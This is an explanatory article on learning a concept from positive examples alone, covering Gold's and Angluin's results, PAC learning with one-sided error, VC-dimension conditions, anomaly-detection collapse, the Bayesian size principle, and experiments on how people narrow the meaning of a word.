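# Learning a concept from positive examples alone, and how far its boundary spreads

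## What does it mean to learn a concept from positive examples alone?

In machine learning, learning a concept from positive examples alone means that an algorithm sees only examples that belong to a class and must then decide which new things belong. For example, a hospital database lists patients diagnosed with diabetes but does not identify anyone as free of it, and a bird survey records only where people saw the bird. The algorithm has to draw the boundary of the class using examples from one side of it. If the boundary is too tight, it leaves out real members, and testing it on members held back from training can reveal this error. The data contain no known outsiders, so there is no similar test for a boundary loose enough to let them in.

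*What is Learnable in Valiant's Theory of the Learnable?* (Hanneke, Velegkas and colleagues, 2026) traces the problem of learning from positive examples alone to E. Mark Gold's 1967 model of language learning, where the learner sees only correct examples. *A Theory of the Learnable* (Valiant, 1984), a founding paper of learning theory, also uses this setting, although textbooks usually present its theory with both positive and negative examples.

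Tom Mitchell's textbook chapter *Concept Learning and the General-to-Specific Ordering* introduces much of the vocabulary with a toy task, predicting the days on which a man named Aldo enjoys his favorite water sport. The **target concept** is the class that the developer wants the learner to recognize, here the set of enjoyable days. A **positive example** is an item labeled as a member of that class. Six attributes describe each day (sky, temperature, wind and so on), which makes 96 possible days, and any of the 2^96 subsets of those days could be the target concept. A learner with no preference among these subsets could conclude nothing about a day it had not seen, because for every subset that fits the examples and includes that day, another fits just as well and leaves it out.

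So a learner has to choose from a restricted set of possible boundaries, called its **hypothesis class**. Mitchell's learner considers only the 973 rules that fix some attributes and leave the others free. This restriction is one form of **inductive bias**, which is anything that makes a learner prefer one boundary to another that fits the examples equally well. Choosing the narrowest rule that fits is another form. All learning needs some inductive bias, but the choice of boundary depends more on it when the examples are all positive, because there are no labeled non-members to correct it.

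A **neighbor** is a non-member whose measured features resemble those of members. **Boundary spread** occurs when a learned concept extends to non-members, especially neighbors.

Learning from positive examples alone is hard because the learner trains only on members of the concept but is tested on non-members too. *Surprises in Proper Positive-Only Learning* (Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) defines this setting formally. Items come from an unknown distribution D over the whole population, and the learner sees independent draws from D₊, which is D restricted to members. The learner's error is the probability that it misclassifies a fresh draw from D.

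### Why labeled non-members are missing

Cost is the most obvious reason to learn from positive examples alone. In the search for genes that cause disease, the known disease genes are the positive examples, and Bekker and Davis (2018) point out in *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data* that testing every other candidate would be very expensive.

More often, nobody records the negatives. Medical records list the diseases a doctor has found but usually omit the ones the patient lacks, and many people with diabetes are never diagnosed. Knowledge bases, which are databases of facts, store true statements and no false ones. Somebody who ignores an advertisement may dislike it or never have noticed it. For wildlife records, *In-Context Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2026) treats the status of a location without a sighting as unknown. Even an explicit "no" can be unreliable, because people deny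 habits that carry stigma. Bekker and Davis cite research in which smoking may have been underestimated by up to 47%.

The remaining reason is that, even with an unlimited budget, it is unclear what a fair sample of non-members would look like, since they often have nothing in common except that they are not members. Valiant made this point in a companion paper of 1984, which Ben-David and colleagues quote. He wrote that one can reasonably talk about how the attributes of elephants are distributed, but may prefer not to discuss "the distribution of the attributes of non-elephants". In line with this, Valiant required a learner that never accepts a non-member and misses only a small fraction of members. He noted that tolerating both kinds of mistake would mean putting a probability distribution on the non-members too.

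The same problem arose in later fields. One is anomaly detection, the task of spotting events unlike normal ones, such as intrusions into a computer network. Chong, Ruff and colleagues (2020), in *Simple and Effective Prevention of Mode Collapse in Deep One-Class Classification*, observe that anomalies are too diverse to collect in full, and that a detector trained on known ones isn't guaranteed to catch new types. For text generators, Hanneke and colleagues note that valid text is abundant while invalid text has no canonical distribution.

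This complicates data collection and also affects what an error rate means. The measured rate at which a learner accepts non-members depends on which non-members it is tested on. An elephant detector that looks flawless when tested on teacups may still mistake rhinoceroses for elephants.

### Positives, unlabeled items and demonstrations

In **positive-only learning**, the learner's only data are labeled members of the concept. Valiant's learner had somewhat more. A routine named EXAMPLES supplied random members, and another, ORACLE, indicated whether any item the learner submitted was a member. The learner could therefore use ORACLE to acquire labels one at a time, including negative ones.

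**PU learning** adds unlabeled items, each of which may be a non-member or a member that nobody labeled. *Learning from positive and unlabeled examples* (Mansouri and Ben-David, 2025) gives the example of a company that wants to predict who will use its mobile app. The positives are current users, and the unlabeled items are random people from a wider pool. The proportion of members among the unlabeled items depends on the **class prior**, which is the share of the whole population that belongs to the target concept, and the **label frequency**, which is the share of members that carry a label.

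When the examples are **demonstrations** of a wanted behavior, such as a task performed correctly or a piece of good text, the learner has to produce something new of the same kind instead of sorting what it is given. The task still involves a boundary, though nobody asks for it directly, because the learner's outputs have to be acceptable ones.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) made this connection exact for language models in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They assumed that the training text contains only valid statements. They then imagined a second task, Is-It-Valid, in which a classifier trains on an even mixture of valid statements and errors, each correctly labelled. Any language model can serve as such a classifier if statements count as valid when the model gives them a probability above a certain threshold. From this they proved that the model's rate of generating errors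 is at least about twice its misclassification rate on Is-It-Valid, minus two correction terms. One term is small when possible errors far outnumber valid answers, and the other is small when the model's probabilities are well calibrated.

Birthdays are the clearest example. Each person has one correct date, and the 364 wrong dates, which have the same form, are its neighbors in the sense defined above. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the result predicts that a model that has completed only this first stage of training will invent dates for at least a fifth of them. Two kinds of model avoid these errors, one that always replies "I don't know" and one that only repeats its training text, but neither has generalized at all.

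Labeled errors would apparently help a good deal here. The survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) reports that during a critical phase of training, one negative example can improve accuracy up to ten times as much as a positive one. That figure is a best case and applies to plausible falsehoods, which someone first has to find or write.

### A worked example: 100,000 phone users

One invented case will serve from here on. A phone network has 100,000 users, and 1,000 of them belong to a group that an investigator wants to find. The class prior is therefore 1%. The investigator knows the names of 200 members, so the label frequency is 20%. Another 2,000 users are neighbors: relatives who ring the members every day, or drivers who cover the same roads at the same hours. The remaining 97,000 have call patterns unlike those of the group. (Governments have run real searches of this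 general kind, which a later section examines.)

A classifier trained on the 200 known members accepts 800 members and 1,200 neighbors, and nobody else. Four standard measures describe the result:

- **Recall**, the share of true members that the learner accepts, is 800 / 1,000 = 80%.
- **Precision**, the share of accepted items that are true members, is 800 / 2,000 = 40%.
- The **false positive rate**, the share of non-members that the learner accepts, is 1,200 / 99,000, or about 1.2%.
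- **Accuracy**, the share of all verdicts that are correct, is (800 + 97,800) / 100,000 = 98.6%.

Six in ten of the people on the system's list do not belong there, but an official who heard only the accuracy and the false positive rate would think the system excellent. Both figures look good because the 97,000 dissimilar users are easy to reject, and each rejection raises the accuracy and lowers the false positive rate. Among the neighbors alone, the classifier accepts 1,200 of 2,000, a false positive rate of 60%. Accuracy is uninformative here because a program that accepted nobody would score 99%, higher than the classifier.

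The arithmetic works for any population. Write π for the class prior, r for recall and f for the false positive rate. Then

precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f).

With π = 0.01, r = 0.8 and f = 0.0121, this gives a precision of 0.008 / 0.020, the 40% above. If r and f stay the same, precision rises to 98.5% when half the population belongs to the group and drops to about 6% when one user in a thousand does. The rarer the members, the smaller the false positive rate must be for an accepted person to be a likely member. In the original population, 90% precision at the same recall would allow only 89 wrongly accepted users, a false positive rate below 0.1%.

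The investigator cannot look these numbers up either. If the 200 known members are typical, the classifier accepts about 160 of them, which gives a fair estimate of recall. The investigator can also count the 2,000 accepted users. But 1,840 of those users have no label, and the records do not show which are the 640 undiscovered members and which are the 1,200 neighbors. If the group had 2,500 members and the classifier accepted 2,000 of them and no one else, precision would be 100%, but the investigator would see the same 160 out of 200 and the same total of 2,000. Bekker and Davis state that positive and unlabeled data are enough to calculate recall but not the false positive rate. The investigator could calculate the false positive rate with the class prior, which is the fraction of all users who belong to the group, but does not know how large the group is.

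### Why "accept everything" fits the examples

A positive example can rule out a boundary only by falling outside it, so further examples can force the boundary to expand but never to shrink. In Mitchell's toy task, the hypothesis class includes a rule that accepts everything, under which Aldo enjoys every day. No number of positive examples can contradict that rule.

The usual way to train a classifier is to pick the one that makes the fewest mistakes on the training data. Mansouri and Ben-David warn that this may fail badly when learning from positive examples alone, because the method's guarantees assume labels from both classes. The phone network illustrates how this can happen. The table compares the classifier with four cruder rules, assuming that the known members are typical.

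| Rule | Known members accepted (of 200) | Recall | Precision | False positive rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept nobody | 0 | 0% | undefined | 0% | 99.0% |
| Accept only the 200 known members | 200 | 20% | 100% | 0% | 99.2% |
| The classifier | 160 | 80% | 40% | 1.2% | 98.6% |
| Accept all members and neighbors | 200 | 100% | 33% | 2.0% | 98.0% |
| Accept everybody | 200 | 100% | 1% | 100% | 1.0% |

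Three of the rules fit the known members perfectly. One accepts only those members, one also accepts all their neighbors, and one accepts everything. The classifier scores worse than all three when it is tested only on its training examples.

Neural networks can reach the last of these solutions during ordinary training. Deep SVDD (support vector data description) is an anomaly detection method that trains a network on normal items only. The network maps each item to a point, and training moves these points as close as possible to a fixed center. The finished detector flags any item whose point lands far from the center. If the network learns to send every input to the center, the detector accepts everything. *Constrained Adaptive Projection with Pretrained Features for Anomaly Detection* (2021) describes the simplest case, in which all the network's weights are zero. Every input then yields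 the same output, and if that output is the center, the training objective is at its optimum.

Engineers call this failure hypersphere collapse, and *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (2020) describes how to prevent it as a recurring question. The early remedies restricted the network's design. According to the survey *One-Class Classification* (2021), letting the network learn its own center leads to collapse, and so does including bias terms, the constants that a network adds to its internal sums. Chong and colleagues lifted some of these restrictions and changed the training objective. One version gives the network a side task of matching random labels, which it cannot do if all points coincide. Another adds a penalty when the points in a batch are too close together. Both versions prevent collapse, but neither adds information about where the boundary between members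 and their neighbors lies.

A labeled outsider provides some evidence against accepting everything. *HyperCore* (2025), a method for choosing useful training items from noisy data, uses a similar objective but includes items from other classes. A single such item in a batch makes the loss of the collapsed solution infinite. How much an outsider rules out depends on how similar it is to the positive examples. On the phone network, one labeled outsider from the 97,000 dissimilar users would rule out accepting everybody. It would not rule out accepting all 3,000 similar callers, because only a labeled outsider among those callers counts against that rule.

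## When can positive examples by themselves fix a boundary?

Without negative examples, something else has to rule out boundaries that are too wide. The hypothesis class can do this if few of its boundaries fit the examples but extend beyond the target. Theorists have worked out which classes are suitable, first for learners with unlimited time and later for those with a limited random sample.

### Gold's theorem

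In Gold's 1967 model, a language is a set of strings, and the learner knows which languages are possible. It receives an endless list of strings from one of them. The strings can come in any order and repeat, but every string in the language must eventually appear. After each string, the learner guesses the language. It succeeds if it eventually settles on the correct language and never changes its guess again. A class of languages is learnable if a single learner succeeds on every language in it, whatever order the strings come in. *Learning Indexed Families of Recursive Languages from Positive Data* (Lange, Zeugmann and Zilles, 2007) surveys what followed from this definition.

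Whole numbers can stand in for strings. The class of all finite sets of numbers is learnable, because the learner can name the set of numbers it has received so far. Once the last new number has arrived, that answer is correct and never changes. But if the class also includes the set of all whole numbers, no learner can learn every set in it.

*Gold's Theorem and Cognitive Science* (Johnson, 2004) presents the proof as a strategy for fooling any learner. The learner receives only 1s until it names the set {1}, then 1s and 2s until it names {1, 2}, then 3 is added, and so on. If at some stage the learner never names the set it is being shown, it fails to learn that finite set. If it always does, the list eventually includes every positive whole number, but the learner changes its answer infinitely often, so it fails to learn the set of all positive whole numbers.

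If a learner jumps to "all whole numbers" too early and the target is {1, 2, 3}, every later example will fit its answer, so no positive example can reveal the mistake. The regular languages and the context-free languages, two standard families in computer science, each include all the finite languages and some infinite ones, so neither family is learnable from positive examples alone.

Johnson's main purpose is to correct misreadings of the theorem. The difficulty comes from how the languages in a class nest inside one another, and one misreading is that it comes from the complexity of the languages. Any single language, however complex, is trivially learnable by a program that always names it. An infinite class of languages that have no strings in common is also trivially learnable.

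The theorem covers every learner, however clever, including one that treats the long absence of a string as a sign that the string does not belong to the language. This strategy fails because any string in the language may first appear arbitrarily late in the list. A bias can therefore help if it removes languages from the class, but not if it only changes the order of the guesses.

### Angluin's tell-tale sets

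Dana Angluin found that every language in a learnable class must have a **tell-tale**. A tell-tale for a language L is a finite set T of strings from L such that no language in the class contains T and is a proper subset of L. Once all of T has appeared, the learner can safely guess L. If the target is some other language that contains T, it must include at least one string outside L, and that string will eventually appear and show that the guess is wrong.

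In the class of finite sets of whole numbers, each set is its own tell-tale. The set of all whole numbers has no tell-tale, because every finite subset of it is itself a smaller member of the class. Adding that set therefore makes the class impossible to learn from positive examples alone.

Angluin's learner works through a fixed list of the possible languages. At each step it names the first one that contains every string so far and whose tell-tale has already appeared. It needs a procedure that generates the tell-tales, but the procedure does not have to indicate when a tell-tale is complete. The learner may therefore name a language too early, based on a partial tell-tale, and withdraw it when the procedure produces another element that has not yet appeared among the examples. This lets it drop a guess that is too broad even though no example contradicts it. Lange and Zeugmann proved that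 for some learnable classes, no learner succeeds if it changes its guess only when an example contradicts it.

A small change to a class of languages can determine whether it is learnable from positive examples. Angluin studied languages defined by patterns in which some parts may repeat. If every such part must be present, a short string can come only from short patterns, so it belongs to only finitely many of the languages, and the class is learnable. If these parts may be absent, the class is not learnable for any alphabet of two or more symbols.

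Gold's model sets no limit on how many examples a successful learner may need. When two languages share strings, the first billion examples can all belong to both. Johnson contrasts this with children, who reliably acquire a language within a few years, after about 4.3 million sentences by one estimate he cites. Gold's definition also requires the learner to succeed on every possible order of examples, however strange. Shafer (2021), in *Language Identification in the Limit*, uses these limitations to motivate Valiant's "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning, the model that replaced Gold's.

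### Random examples and the closure

In the PAC model, the examples are random and the learner may be slightly wrong. A positive-only learner receives n independent draws from D₊, the distribution of members. With probability at least 1 − δ, it must output a boundary whose error over the whole population D is at most ε. The number n may depend on ε, δ and the hypothesis class, but the same n must be enough for every population and every target in the class.

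Two definitions describe what the examples establish. The **version space** is the set of all hypotheses that accept every example. The **closure** of the examples is the set of items that every hypothesis in the version space accepts. If the hypothesis class contains the target, then the version space does too, so the closure lies inside the target. A learner that outputs the closure therefore never accepts a non-member. Its error is **one-sided**, because it can only miss members. (Valiant's original learner had to meet the same standard.)

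The simplest example is a rectangle. Suppose the phone investigator measures each user's calls per day and kilometers traveled, and the group consists of exactly those users whose values both fall within certain ranges. On a chart, the group fills a rectangle with sides parallel to the axes. The closure of the known members is the smallest such rectangle that contains them all.

To see how many examples the box needs, let ε be the share of members that it may miss. Inside the true rectangle, mark a strip along each of the four sides, just wide enough to hold a fraction ε/4 of the members. If at least one example falls in each strip, the box reaches into all four, and any member it misses lies in one of the strips. It then misses at most ε of the members. The chance that n random members all avoid a given strip is (1 − ε/4)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−nε/4). The chance that they avoid at least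 one of the four is at most 4e^(−nε/4). This is no more than δ when

n ≥ (4/ε) ln(4/δ).

For ε = δ = 0.05, the formula gives 80 × ln 80, or 351 examples. With that many, the investigator can be 95% confident that the box contains at least 95% of the group, and certain that it contains nobody else. With the 200 known members of the running example, the formula gives a recall of at least about 91%, at the same 95% confidence.

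The guarantee weakens as the number of measurements grows. With ten measurements, the box has twenty sides and the formula becomes (20/ε) ln(20/δ). The investigator would need about 2,400 examples for the original guarantee. With 200 examples, the guaranteed recall would be only 40%. Precision would still be 100%, because the closure stays inside the target however few examples there are.

### Why half-planes fail

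A half-plane is everything on one side of a straight line. Half-planes are not learnable from positive examples alone, even though they are simpler shapes than rectangles. A classifier that adds two weighted measurements and applies a threshold has a straight-line boundary.

To see why, suppose a million points lie on a circle. A straight line can separate any one of them from the rest, so a half-plane can contain the other 999,999. One point, picked at random, is the outsider and holds half of the population. The other half is spread evenly over the remaining points, all of which are members. After 10,000 positive examples, a learner has not seen at least 990,000 of the points, and it cannot tell which of these is the outsider. If it accepts all the unseen points, it accepts the outsider, and its error is one half. If it rejects them all, it misses about 99% of the members, and its error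 is again about one half. Accepting only some of them gives the same expected error. A larger sample would not help, because the same example can be built with more points on the circle.

The general condition uses the **VC dimension** (after Vapnik and Chervonenkis), which measures how flexible a class is. A class **shatters** a set of points if, for every subset of them, some hypothesis accepts that subset and rejects the rest. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set the class shatters, or infinite if there is no largest. It is 4 for rectangles with sides parallel to the axes and 3 for half-planes. A class is learnable from positive and negative examples together exactly when its VC dimension is finite, so both of these classes are learnable that way.

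A class of hypotheses is learnable from positive examples alone exactly when the class of all intersections of finitely many of its hypotheses has finite VC dimension. Ben-David and colleagues trace this theorem to a 1989 thesis by Gereb-Graus. Rectangles meet this condition because the intersection of two overlapping rectangles is another rectangle, so the VC dimension stays finite. Intersections of half-planes include polygons with any number of sides. For any finite set of points on a circle, a polygon can contain any chosen subset and exclude the rest, so the VC dimension of the intersections is infinite and half-planes are not learnable from positive examples alone.

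The closure behaves in each case as the theorem implies. The closure of a sample of points from a half-plane is their convex hull, the region enclosed by a rubber band stretched around them. When the members lie on a circle, the hull meets the circle only at the examples, so it leaves out every other member.

### When the answer must belong to the hypothesis class

The learners in the previous theorem may output any set, including one outside the hypothesis class, such as a polygon when the target is a half-plane. This is called **improper** learning. A **proper** learner must return a member of the class, which matters to a developer who needs the answer to have a particular form. This requirement doesn't affect which classes are learnable from positive and negative examples together, but it does affect which are learnable from positives alone.

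Ben-David and colleagues show this with a class of just two hypotheses, {0, 1} and {0, 2}. If every example is 0, the closure is {0}, which is safe but not in the class. A proper learner must also accept either 1 or 2, and if half of the population is at the wrong one, its error is one half. Choosing between them by coin toss would still leave a 50% chance of that error.

Natarajan (1987) required proper learners to have one-sided error. Sharma and Sun (2025), in *Conservative classifiers do consistently well with improving agents*, describe a situation where this requirement is useful. A school publishes its admission rule, and applicants change their profiles to satisfy it. If the rule accepts even one profile it should reject, many applicants may move to that profile.

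Natarajan's condition for learning a class from positive examples alone is that its VC dimension is finite and the closure of every sample belongs to the class. He conjectured that tolerating a few false positives would not make more classes learnable. Ben-David and colleagues disproved this in June 2026 with the class made up of {1}, {2} and every set {1, 2, i} where i is 3 or more.

Suppose a sample from this class contains many 1s, many 2s and nothing else. The target must then be {1, 2, i} for some i that is rare among the members. The closure {1, 2} is not in the class, so a proper learner must add a third number. If it picks one at random from N candidates, any particular non-member has at most a 1/N chance of being added, so on average the learner wrongly accepts at most 1/N of the population. A large enough N makes this error as small as the developer likes, even without the closure.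 Missing the true i adds little error because i is rare.

Ben-David and colleagues call the general property **uniform exterior separability**. It requires that for every tolerance η there is a list length M that works for all samples. Each sample must have a list of M hypotheses, all of which accept every example, such that no item outside the closure belongs to more than a fraction η of the list. A learner that picks from this list at random wrongly accepts any given non-member with probability at most η. A class is properly learnable from positive examples exactly when it has this property and a finite VC dimension.

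Positive examples can fail to fix a boundary because the learner's possible answers share false positives. Suppose each hypothesis consists of 1, 2 and every number from some starting point upward. After seeing only 1s and 2s, the learner must choose a starting point. However it randomizes, nearly all of its possible answers contain any sufficiently large number, so it will probably include that number even if it is a non-member. The learner can still succeed in a weaker sense by choosing later starting points as the sample grows, until they pass the true one. But the number of examples this takes depends on the true starting point, which is unknown.

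### How much depends on randomness

Some classes are properly learnable only if the learner can make random choices. Suppose the class is all pairs {0, i}, where i is 1 or more, and every example is 0. A learner without randomness always gives the same answer, say {0, 7}, for a given number of zeros. If half of the population is at 7 and the target is {0, 8}, the learner's error is one half. A randomized learner can choose i at random from many numbers, which makes 7 an unlikely choice.

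Sometimes the sample can supply the randomness. For the class that refuted Natarajan's conjecture, the learner can use the number of 1s in the sample to choose i, because this number varies unpredictably between samples when 1 and 2 are both common. If one of them is rare, the learner does better to answer {1} or {2}, even though this rejects a few examples it knows to be members. Ben-David and colleagues prove that no deterministic proper learner for this class can succeed while accepting every example it receives.

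The remaining question was which classes a proper learner can handle without random choices. *Deterministic Proper Positive-Only Learning Is Independent of ZFC* (Ben-David, Mansouri and Mehrotra, November 2026) constructs a class of VC dimension 2 for which the usual axioms of mathematics (ZFC) can neither prove nor disprove that such a learner exists, although a randomized learner provably succeeds.

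The main hypotheses in their class share a huge set A, and each adds one item, called a marker, from an infinite supply. If the examples all come from A, the learner has to accept some marker without evidence, and it must vary its choice from sample to sample. When A is no larger than the set of real numbers, the learner can base its choice on how the examples are arranged. When A is vastly larger, a theorem about infinite sets shows that any fixed rule selects the same marker for all samples of distinct items from some infinite subset of A. The rule then fails on a population with many non-members at that marker. The A in their construction has an intermediate size, and the axioms of set theory do not settle whether it is larger or smaller than the set of real numbers.

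This has no practical consequence for developers. On any countable domain, which covers anything a computer can store, a class can be learned deterministically exactly when it meets the two conditions for randomized learners and the closure of every single example belongs to the class. The domains where the axioms prove that this characterization fails are larger than any set obtained from the real numbers by taking the set of all subsets finitely many times.

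### What a smoothness assumption adds

The circle example relies on an extreme population, with half of everyone at a single point that the learner has no reason to suspect. Lee, Mehrotra and Zampetakis (2025), in *Smoothed Analysis of Learning from Positive Samples*, avoid such cases by giving the learner a second sample. It comes from a reference distribution R, which may differ from the true population D but must cover all of it. Formally, for known constants σ (between 0 and 1) and q (at least 1), every region S must satisfy

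D(S) ≤ (1/σ) · R(S)^(1/q).

If R is an even mixture of the real population and irrelevant items, the condition holds with σ = 1/2 and q = 1. On the circle, the outsider's point makes up half of D, so it makes up at least a quarter of R. It therefore appears often in the reference sample but never among the positives, which is strong evidence that it is not a member.

Under this assumption, every class of finite VC dimension becomes learnable, including half-planes. The number of examples needed grows roughly in proportion to the VC dimension divided by (εσ)^(2q), so a loose match between R and D requires many more examples. With ε = 0.05 and σ = 0.5, dividing by this term multiplies the number by 1,600 if q = 1 and by 2.56 million if q = 2.

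The method looks for a hypothesis that accepts almost all the positives and as few reference items as possible. R may contain many items where the real population has none, and avoiding them in a single search can distort the boundary. The learner therefore runs about 1/ε searches, each limited to the region where the previous one may have performed badly, and outputs the intersection of the results. This makes it an improper learner, and Lee and colleagues show that proper learning remains impossible in this setting.

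The reference sample is a form of unlabeled data, so the result is not strictly about learning from positives alone. (A later section explains what unlabeled data add when they come from the true population.) The assumption suits some real data. In the search for disease genes, the positives come from specialized studies, while the reference sample may consist of all known genes, a wider set than the relevant ones. Under this condition, R can be too broad, but it must include every kind of item that the classifier will later be used on.

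### Applying the theorems

The guarantee of no false positives depends on the target belonging to the hypothesis class, and positive examples cannot confirm that it does. Suppose the investigator's box, drawn around the 200 known members, also contains 1,200 relatives and drivers with similar calling and travel habits. Then the group does not fill a rectangle on those two measurements, so the guarantee does not apply, but the investigator could not tell this from the known members. The recall estimate would still be valid, because the four-strip argument depends only on how the members are spread.

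A richer hypothesis class is more likely to contain the target, but its closure is smaller. If a class can separate any set of items from the rest, as a large enough neural network can on a finite data set, some hypothesis accepts the examples and nothing else. The closure then contains only the known members, and recall on the phone network falls to 20%. If such a neural network accepts anyone new, it does so because of its inductive bias, and the guarantee for the closure does not cover those people.

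The impossibility results show only that no method works for every population, and their proofs use populations designed to defeat the learner. Johnson compares Gold's theorem with Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which implies that no calculator can compute every truth of arithmetic but does not stop real calculators from working. Similarly, a linear classifier trained on positives may work well on a particular population. The comparison is less reassuring when neighbors are common. The circle example needs only a large group of outsiders whom the positives give no reason to exclude, and the 2,000 neighbors on the phone network may be such a group.

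Random sampling provides one kind of evidence that Gold's model lacks. If a boundary extends far beyond the examples and the members are spread evenly within it, a large sample should include some members from the outer region, so their absence counts against that boundary. The size principle, which the next section explains, is a rule for using this evidence to choose among boundaries that all fit the examples.

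## Where does a learner stop when several boundaries fit?

Suppose a learner sees 3, 5, 13 and 19 as examples of an unknown set of whole numbers from 1 to 100. The set could be the odd numbers, the primes, the numbers below 20, or just those four. All four sets contain every example, so the learner needs an inductive bias to choose among them. Psychologists have studied two such biases in people. One depends on how close a new item is to the examples, and the other on how someone picked the examples. Engineers mostly rely on closeness.

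### The generalization gradient

In 1987 Roger Shepard proposed that people's willingness to extend a category from a single example to a new item declines roughly exponentially with the distance between the two. This decline is called the **generalization gradient**. Shepard measured distance in a "psychological space", a map that places two items close together if people or animals readily treat them alike.

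Shepard's explanation assumes that the members fill a connected region of unknown size and position. Suppose the phone investigator knows of only one member, who makes 40 calls a day, and the group is everyone whose daily calls fall within some range. If the range has width s and is equally likely to start anywhere that keeps 40 inside it, it also contains a user d calls away with probability 1 − d/s, or zero if d is larger than s. If widths of 10, 20 and 40 are equally likely, a user 5 calls away belongs with probability 71%, a user 15 calls away with 29%, and a user 30 calls away with 8%. The probability falls steeply near the example and more slowly further out. If the investigator's probability density for the width is proportional to s·e^(−s/μ), where μ is a constant that sets the scale, the probability of membership averaged over widths is exactly e^(−d/μ).

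The gradient covers only one example. It can be extended to several by adding up the gradients around each, but then a further example can only make other items more acceptable. *Sample size, number of categories and sampling assumptions* (Hendrickson, Perfors and colleagues, 2019) points out that leading models of categorization and of generalization differ qualitatively. In models that add up similarities, the range of accepted items expands with more examples, while in the model described next it can shrink.

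### The size principle

Joshua Tenenbaum and Thomas Griffiths extended Shepard's account in 2001 to several examples, and to concepts such as "prime" where distance means little. They assumed that the examples are random draws from the concept. If a hypothesis h has |h| members, each draw from it has probability 1/|h|. Bayes' rule then gives

P(h | examples) ∝ P(h) × (1/|h|)ⁿ

for every hypothesis that contains all n examples, and zero for the others. P(h) is the **prior**, the plausibility of h before any examples arrive. The preference for smaller hypotheses is the **size principle**.

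There are 25 primes and 50 odd numbers between 1 and 100, so each of the four examples is twice as likely under "primes" as under "odd numbers". Together they favor "primes" by 2⁴, or 16 to 1, before accounting for priors. After ten such examples the ratio would be 1,024 to 1. "Odd numbers" becomes less likely because ten odd numbers chosen at random would probably include one that isn't prime, such as 9 or 15.

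The learner can add up the probabilities of all the hypotheses that contain a new number, rather than pick one hypothesis, to find how likely the number is to belong to the concept. With these two hypotheses and equal priors, the probability that 9 belongs is 1/3 after one example and 1/17 after four.

The size principle cannot do this work without a prior. The set containing only 3, 5, 13 and 19 beats "primes" by (25/4)⁴, or about 1,500 to 1. Xu and Tenenbaum (2007), in *Word Learning as Bayesian Inference*, point out that a learner with equal priors on all possible sets would always prefer the examples and nothing else, and so would never generalize. Suppose instead that "primes" has some prior probability, and that all 3.9 million sets of four numbers share the same amount between them. "Primes" then beats the four-number set by about 2,600 to 1. (A later section discusses proposals to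 give AI agents deliberately narrow concepts.)

The hypotheses and their priors must come from outside the formula, and similarity is one possible source. Xu and Tenenbaum built their hypotheses from people's ratings of the similarity between pairs of objects. Poth (2022), in *Refining the Bayesian Approach to Unifying Generalisation*, argues that the Bayesian account complements similarity-based explanations rather than replacing them.

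### When the examples do not come from the concept

The factor (1/|h|)ⁿ applies only when the examples are drawn at random from the concept, which psychologists call **strong sampling**. Under **weak sampling**, the items are chosen independently of the concept and then labeled. Suppose the learner picks 3, 5, 13 and 19 and asks whether each one belongs. All four answers are "yes" whether the concept is the primes or the odd numbers, so both hypotheses give those answers a probability of 1. The ratio is therefore 1 to 1 instead of 16 to 1, and asking about more odd primes will not change it.

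The 16 to 1 advantage returns if someone draws numbers at random from 1 to 100 and shows the learner only the members, because every member is then equally likely to appear. A mixture of the two sampling processes gives an advantage in between, about 7.7 to 1 if each example had an even chance of coming from either.

These differences become enormous in larger samples. On the phone network, one boundary might contain only the 1,000 members, while another also takes in the 2,000 neighbors. If the hypothesis class includes both boundaries and the 200 known members are a random sample of the group, the sample favors the narrower boundary by 3²⁰⁰ to 1, a number with 96 digits. That would be overwhelming evidence against boundary spread, even with no labeled outsiders. But if the investigator found all 200 by tracing one member's contacts, the same formula would favor a boundary around that circle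 of contacts and exclude the rest of the group with similar confidence.

### Do people narrow a word as examples accumulate?

Xu and Tenenbaum tested the size principle by teaching people invented words. They showed 22 adults photographs of objects that a puppet called, say, "feps", and asked them to pick out the other feps from 24 photographs of animals, vegetables and vehicles. After seeing one Dalmatian, the adults chose 76% of the dogs of other breeds and 9% of the other animals. After three Dalmatians, they chose only 16% of the other dogs. After three different animals, they chose 87% of the other animals. (These figures are averages that include matching trials with vegetables and vehicles.)

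Two more experiments, each with 36 children aged three and four, gave similar but noisier results. In one, the experimenter named the single object three times, so all the children heard the word equally often. The children who saw three different objects still generalized less, so repetition of the word does not explain the narrowing.

Spencer, Perone and colleagues (2011) suspected a simpler cause. Seeing three near-identical objects side by side draws attention to the details they share, and remembering those details could narrow the choice without any reasoning about samples. When the researchers repeated the experiment with the photographs appearing one at a time, the effect reversed, and doubling the number of examples to six did not restore the original effect. The table shows how many objects from the wider everyday category, such as dogs of other breeds, participants chose in each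 study.

| Experiment | Participants | After one example | After several near-identical examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and Tenenbaum, adults | 22 | 76% | 16% |
| Xu and Tenenbaum, children, free choice | 36 | 31% | 13% |
| Xu and Tenenbaum, children, yes or no | 36 | 40% | 6% |
| Spencer and colleagues, side by side | 19 | 48% | 11% |
| Spencer and colleagues, one at a time | 20 | 31% | 53% |
| Spencer and colleagues, one at a time, six examples | 19 | 40% | 52% |

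The two teams had also used different trial orders. Lewis and Frank (2018), in *Still Suspicious*, ran 12 online experiments with 50 participants each, varying the order, the timing and two other details of the design. When the trials with one example came first, people interpreted words much more narrowly after three examples than after one, by 1.1 to 1.4 standard deviations, even if the photographs appeared one at a time. When the trials with three examples came first, the effect disappeared or reversed. Lewis and Frank suggest that people who had already seen three Dalmatians treated the single one that came later as a fourth example, and so interpreted its name narrowly too. They acknowledge that one result weakens this explanation. Giving the single Dalmatian a different name made no difference, although a new word should have signaled a new category.

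People seem to take into account how the examples were chosen. Lewis and Frank cite earlier experiments in which learners narrowed the concept only when an informative teacher chose the examples. The theory predicts this, because the resemblance between the examples is evidence for a narrower concept only if the person who chose them knew the concept.

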